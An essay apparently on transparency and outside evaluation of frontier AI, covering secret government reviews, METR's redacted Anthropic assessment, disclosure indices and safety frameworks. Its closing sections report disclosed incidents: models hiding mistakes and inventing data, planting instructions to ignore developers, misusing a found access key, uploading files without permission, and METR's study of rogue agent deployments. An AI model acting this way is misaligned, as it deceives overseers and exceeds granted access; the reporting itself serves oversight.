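Commentators disagreed about what Britain should conclude. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the review went without some of the best available expertise. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain could not base its AI strategy on such access for more than about two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

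### A proposal for coordinated disclosure

Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to share warnings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that people can use for both harm and defence, such as finding software flaws. The proposal adapts the coordinated disclosure that security researchers use for software flaws.

Whoever finds such an ability in a model reports the evidence to a central clearinghouse, called the coordinator. Some reports could be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator passes the important ones to defenders, who analyse the danger and respond to it. In the pathogen example, a developer would report its test result and the coordinator would alert biosecurity agencies. If three developers reported similar results, the coordinator could see a trend that none of them could see alone. This system aims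 to give the government and other defenders as much time as possible.

The United States now has parts of this system, mostly for cybersecurity:

| Part of the proposal | What the United States has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People who look for dangerous abilities | Developers, CAISI and third-party evaluators | A guarantee that someone independent tests every frontier model |
| Compulsory reports | State laws on incidents; the federal task force's demand for reports of security incidents | A federal law that makes developers report a dangerous ability before it causes an incident |
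| Voluntary reports | CAISI's agreements; the White House framework | Published rules for the framework |
| Coordinator | An order to the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws | The same for biology and loss of control |
| Defenders | Trusted partners with early access to models | A public account of who they are and how officials choose them |

The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. In July the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear how the government would fund the clearinghouse, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Even a well-funded clearinghouse would not solve the problem in Project Glasswing, where maintainers received reports faster than they could write patches.

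### Secrets that can be stolen

When a government collects information about dangerous models, thieves have another place to steal it from. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become a target. Suppose that each organisation holding a secret has a 2% chance of losing it in any year. If ten organisations hold it and fail independently, the chance that at least one loses it in a year is about 18%.

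The government can reduce this risk by collecting and keeping less information. Officials could test a model on the developer's own servers, without holding a copy of the weights, and delete transcripts once defenders have acted. The American framework's access logs and secure environments would also help. Some risk would remain, but keeping the information from the government would leave defenders without a warning, and attackers could still target the developer, which holds the same secrets.

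### Favoured companies

Officials who decide in secret can favour some companies without anyone noticing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the American framework and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites reporting by Politico. They asked the government not to interfere when developers compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Two Democratic senators have since asked the administration about industry influence on the framework.

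Consulting the largest developers is reasonable in itself, because the review applies to their models and they know how testing works. Many smaller companies will probably never have a covered model, but they cannot plan for a threshold they haven't seen, and they had no chance to object to what the large companies asked for.

Officials could also use confidential rules to punish companies. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. It argues that officials are in effect choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them. After the June restrictions, a company that needs officials' goodwill may not feel free to decline to take part in the framework, even if it is formally voluntary.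 Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision, with hazardous details removed, would make both favouritism and punishment easier to detect.

### Countries left out

An AI-assisted cyberattack can cross borders, so a warning given only to the American government may not reach everyone who needs it. American officials can pass warnings on to allies, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed December's secret cryptographic discovery. But allies get these warnings only when American officials choose to share them, and a warning doesn't let an ally test a model for dangers the Americans have missed.

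Other governments could demand access by law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models sold in Europe and request access to them. Such a law gives a government little leverage over a model the developer doesn't sell in its jurisdiction. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

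### Who checks the government?

If an agency overlooks a danger or ignores a warning, confidentiality can hide the mistake for years. Voters cannot judge a review whose rules and results are both secret. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told followers that America could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

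One reply is that democracies already keep some secrets under supervision. Selected legislators could see CAISI's full results in private, as intelligence committees see classified material, and an inspector could check whether agencies had acted on warnings. The public would have to trust these supervisors, but they would not be reviewing their own work.

A government can also publish its conclusions while keeping dangerous details secret. The British institute has often done this, for example in its reports on Mythos Preview and on the agents' unauthorised actions. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about how fast AI was advancing. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it in full (AI Security Institute, 2026). In the letter, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that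 there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Members of Parliament could therefore question the prime minister about findings that rested partly on confidential access. But the letter is only four pages long, and independent scientists would need to see much more of the evidence to judge whether the institute was right.

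## Can outside evaluators stand in for the public?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a third-party evaluator, which studies the private records and publishes its own conclusions. Readers get the opinion of an outsider who has seen the records, but they don't see the records themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company works with outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to answer to the public for its decisions, but some of its safety information could help malicious people, and other information, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic hopes that evaluators with deep access will come to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

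When an outside evaluator stands in for the public, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. How useful its conclusions are to them depends on what it could see and how much of that it could disclose.

### How much an evaluator gets to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time.

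Access to the model comes in degrees. Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine all of its internal workings and retrain it.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

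Evaluators who know how a developer ran its own tests and how its safeguards work can search for blind spots and check the company's claims. They also need time to design tests, find mistakes in them and run them again. Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three levels:

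| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Finds some dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards, with little danger of leaks | Evaluators miss abilities that the model rarely shows |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A large jump in abilities | Tests can target likely weaknesses | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design |
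| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | Probably the most accurate assessment | More chances to steal weights, tamper with the model or leak secrets |

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

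Wider access creates security risks even if evaluators are honest. People who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. They can also borrow methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. These arrangements take up staff time, and the staff may have no experience with them.

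Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because companies that find their current level of access worthwhile might not think the same of giving more.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest published investigation of this kind. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. If each model helps build the next, AI could advance faster than its safeguards, and outsiders who see only released models would notice late.

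According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used for training), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

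Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models. METR had extensive information and far more time than most evaluators but could not try those models, so the assessment fits none of the three levels of access. This arrangement suited a question about how fast the company was moving, but it would not have suited a test of whether one of those models could help make a weapon.

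METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence comes from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025:

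| Calculation | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because it also reflects the analyst's choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, and most of those choices fit the data about equally well. METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

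Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. That explanation is much harder to defend once the chart includes unreleased models, each of which METR dated from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Outsiders could not have drawn this chart without the company's data.

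METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading, without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

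The interviews suggest how this help works. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more. Another thought hiring had probably sped things up the most. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and the experiments may not produce a better model.

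AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, though some researchers saw early signs that this might soon change. It is also uncertain how well the estimate applies to tasks that are not well specified, where success is harder to measure.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

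METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

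Readers still learned more about these gaps than they would from a typical redacted document, because METR described the redactions and had less reason than a developer would to make them sound unimportant. Under SB 53, a developer describes its own redactions and can choose vague words.

But a description of the redacted evidence can't replace the evidence. METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. The published scores are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's estimate of about a doubling depends partly on how it read the redacted material. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the private case is strong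 or METR read unclear data too confidently. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

The problem is worse for claims about the future. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for a government deciding how quickly to act, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR had examined. Cotra's hope that published evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators was therefore largely unmet in her own organisation's biggest investigation.

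Anthropic gave a serious reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If competitors copied Anthropic's gains, everyone would have less time to prepare. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

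Commercial interest would have led to the same redactions, as it would have with GPT-4. But Anthropic showed the material to an evaluator that doesn't build frontier models and let it announce an uncomfortable result, which a company worried only about embarrassment would probably have avoided. The redactions can protect know-how, but they don't conceal that Anthropic has sped up, and in models of racing that news alone may make rivals hurry.

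### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic makes its case about how much danger its models pose, and it shares the fuller private versions only with selected readers.

In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Journalists repeated the claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its work.

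Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

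The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of the important information. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, whereas in the private version Anthropic estimated almost exactly two and could not rule out a higher figure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of progress the company set in advance as a sign of growing danger. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

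No member of the public could have found this discrepancy, because finding it requires reading both versions. It is the best example so far of what an evaluator can do that a careful outside reader can't. However, METR took nearly 12 weeks after Benzinga's article to publish the correction. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in five and a half months.

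METR had found a different problem in the previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it insufficient. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, but the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

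METR also complained that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then, which was the main issue by August.

### Four companies and few redactions

Earlier in 2026, METR ran a broader exercise that seems much more open. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the strongest internal models of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR read the models' raw chain of thought and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, asked which private details it could disclose, and wrote a public report about all four.

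METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

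METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Its description of the rules makes this less impressive:

- A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have told anyone.
- METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.
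- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

None of the companies could veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, and METR made minor changes.

The number of redactions turns out to be a poor guide to how much control a company had. The table compares this exercise with two of METR's later reviews:

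| Work by METR | What METR saw | What the companies could do | What they redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report | Internal models and private information | Redact private details; withdraw silently | Almost nothing important |
| Review of another part of the August risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review; redact any part of it | Nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Research data, forecasts and interviews | Redact private details | Most of the most informative evidence |

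*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the strictest terms of the three, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers were assessing a finished document that contained less of what a competitor would want, whereas the November assessment directly examined the data on how Anthropic improves its models. An evaluator that asks harder questions should expect more redactions, so a report without any may only mean that the evaluator stayed away from the company's secrets.

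### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later.

In private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cited on 13 October in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). According to Stan's (2026) summary of the article, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

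The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. The second rule would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's.

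Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's redactions three weeks later were a clear example. How quickly the company's methods are improving is a valuable secret, and METR had set out to answer a closely related question.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they understand its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

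On 15 October, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days later, but Anthropic could still have vetoed it because the review had begun under older terms.

In the November assessment, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what evidence METR could print. Anthropic kept Amodei's promise about "key findings", since METR could publish those freely. Because the promise didn't cover the evidence behind the findings, readers can't test METR's conclusions.

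### Can evaluators be independent of the companies they need?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they examine or depend on it for money or operations. METR does well on financial independence. It doesn't accept payment from Anthropic for this work, and in August it reported that donors had committed around $71 million over six months. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI arm, Faculty, became the first evaluator to work inside Anthropic.

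METR depends on developers for access, and no law requires them to invite it back. The writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on these companies. Some of the best evidence for that view comes from METR, which says that its work relies on strong relationships with developers and that this influenced the four-company report. It let companies withdraw quietly for this reason, and objected only to redactions it thought especially important. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". In November METR again acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

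People also move between evaluators and AI developers. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

METR has still published blunt criticism of a developer. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it said publicly that most of its best evidence was missing and that the company might have crossed its own threshold. Evaluators can also find faults that developers then repair, which makes people safer even if the public never sees the details. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

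But METR can't make a company answer its questions. During the November assessment, it planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached any conclusion, and outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it. Under the rules of the four-company report, a company could have left the exercise without the public finding out.

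Legislators have powers that evaluators lack, and some people want them to ask for the missing evidence. On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee requested the full report. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be a legal order rather than a request. Mowshowitz supports the idea, although he accepts the redactions if METR could not have published the report without them.

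Legislators could read the evidence in private, without revealing it to competitors. But they would face the difficulty METR described, that the evidence supports several interpretations and even the researchers who know it best are unsure which is right. A committee would need its own scientists to interpret it, or a second evaluator that had not worked on the first report. If the second evaluator reached a very different figure from the same records, the public would learn how much of METR's estimate rests on judgment, without Anthropic having to publish any secrets.

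## How much do developers disclose, and can it be relied on?

METR has studied the private records of only a few companies. For everything else, outsiders depend on what developers publish, and several research groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose.

### A hundred questions for each company

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled three times since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a large general-purpose model.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the latest edition, from December 2025, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It asks 100 questions about a company and its flagship model, and the company gets a point for each one it answers publicly in enough detail:

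- 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power, energy and water.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it discloses security incidents.

The researchers write down in advance what a sufficient answer to each question would contain. They ask companies to submit a report, search for the information themselves if a company declines, and discuss the scores with the companies. The graders can be strict. DeepSeek disclosed that the data for one stage of training came from crawling the web, but according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the graders objected that this did not separate crawled pages from datasets that others had already published.

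Only ten of the questions are directly about a model's risks and the measures against them, though a few others, such as one on whistleblowers, also relate to safety. All 100 count equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. A high total therefore doesn't show that a company is open about catastrophic risks.

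### Why the average rose and fell

The average score went up by 21 points in 2024 and then lost most of the gain. The researchers also changed their method both times:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who gathered the answers | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |

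In 2024 companies could publish new facts in the reports they sent to the index, and each did so for about 17 questions on average. Some of these facts were valuable, such as several companies' first figures for computing power. But several companies also earned easy points by explaining that they had not paid people to create training data.

The average score fell in 2025 partly because the researchers changed how they measured it. They raised the standard for several questions and added new ones, including one on which no company scored. They also included four companies for the first time, all of which scored poorly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the apparent decline.

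Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, because they know where to find the information and can publish what is missing. Mistral, a French developer, did not write a report in 2025, which may explain some of the drop in its score from 55 to 18.

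Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but withheld all three for its 2025 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, which harder questions can't easily explain because they lower everyone's score.

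### Who discloses, and what they leave out

The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one.

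The industry disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key information about their environmental impact. Six, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they were doing to reduce them.

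The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported major gaps in what xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed about their risk assessments, though some had recently taken steps to improve. Four of the five also scored below average on the transparency index, which did not include Z.ai.

These results are now a year old. The companies' flagship models at the time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The companies have since replaced those models, and SB 53 has taken effect, so the scores can't show whether the new laws have made developers more transparent.

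### Can readers check a system card?

Most companies in the index publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks. But Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to reveal little about their methods and to give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some let third-party evaluators test a model before its release.

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model refused 98% of harmful requests. To check the figure, a reader would need the requests or a fair sample of them, any hidden instructions the model had received, and the rule for what counted as a refusal, since a model that declines and then gives half the answer could count either way. The reader would also need to know whether the model had seen similar requests in training.

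No company scored on the index's new question about that last point, which was whether a developer adequately measures and discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests of its model's abilities. Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's documents how much of a high test score comes from memorization.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold these details, since publishing the prompts from a weapons test could help an attacker or spoil the test. The index can't easily take this into account. It gives a point if outsiders could reproduce the risk tests from published code and prompts, so a company that withholds hazardous prompts loses the same point as one that never documented its method. To tell the two cases apart, readers need to look at the company's explanation, if it gives one.

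### Open weights without safety results

Companies that publish their models' weights can still disclose very little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, gives the results:

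| What the developer had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result by the day of launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The result appeared only after launch for 22 of the 31 models that had one. This delay matters more with open weights, which a developer can't withdraw after release.

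The count leaves out private testing, which developers may have done on many of these models. It also gives a small update as much weight as a flagship model, and the nine companies' releases, about 95 each on average, probably include many minor versions. The period begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results. A count of each company's most capable model in 2026 would be more useful for judging the present danger. The 3.6% figure also can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones without a comparable count of American releases.

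Outsiders can learn some of what developers don't disclose about an open model by running it themselves. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models. Such a test shows how a model behaves, but not what the developer knew when it decided to publish the weights.

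Open weights also reveal little about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate this shortcoming. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so fuller disclosure is possible, at least for a publicly funded project.

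### Promises too vague to check

A company can also publish its whole safety framework and still commit to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it matched whichever company did best:

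| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column suggests that much of the weakness is avoidable. A company could score three times the median by adopting commitments its competitors have already made, especially on governance, where other industries have well-tested practices. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. On risk analysis, even a combination of the companies' best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because the methods for AI are still being developed.

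Suppose a company's framework says that if a model helps novices complete half the steps of a simulated weapons task, the company will not release it until its filters block 99% of testers' harmful requests. (The numbers are invented.) This commitment is checkable because anyone who learned the results of both tests, one of the danger and one of the protection, could tell whether the company had kept it.

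Real frameworks rarely allow this. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often define their limits with words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. On loss of control, most companies describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

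Several companies make promises that depend on what competitors do, because they measure the risk from their own models relative to that from competitors' models. If one company lowers its standards, others can use that as an excuse to lower theirs. Other companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they learned something or found the old commitments inconvenient.

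A low score does not prove that a company is careless. The scores are based on what companies have written, and a company might take precautions it never wrote down or ignore the ones it did. Graders looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was, and their judgments were partly subjective. The criteria also build on a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who helped write the study, so companies that disagree with this approach to risk would score badly even if their own approach worked. But the complaint about vague wording doesn't depend on the scoring system, because outsiders can't hold a company to a published promise if nobody can say what would break it.

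### OpenAI's six incidents

On 16 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published reports on six other cases in which its models misbehaved. Journalists had already found more of its agents misbehaving on the public internet. In response, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

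Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, describes several kinds of misbehaviour during training and testing:

- While training, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling their future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote instructions to ignore its developers' messages into 27 summaries of its own work.
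- A model found someone's access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, used it without permission and then made up earnings figures.
- An unreleased model that had to provide a citation uploaded files to the public internet without permission.
- Models communicated between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

With these reports, other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models, and researchers can design tests for it. The reports also show that the break-in at Hugging Face was not an isolated failure. Without them, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of the incidents, because these involved the training and testing of models, some of them unreleased.

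Notes about hiding mistakes appeared in about 2% of the internal summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol and far less often in those from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the problem, or its monitors may have missed more of Astra's notes, since OpenAI also disclosed that month that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

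### What remains OpenAI's choice

When OpenAI disclosed the incidents, it also announced deadlines for future reports. It will publish an incident it considers "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a closer look within 12. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before it finishes investigating, but can delay the details for legal or security reasons, or to give others time to fix a weakness. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems.

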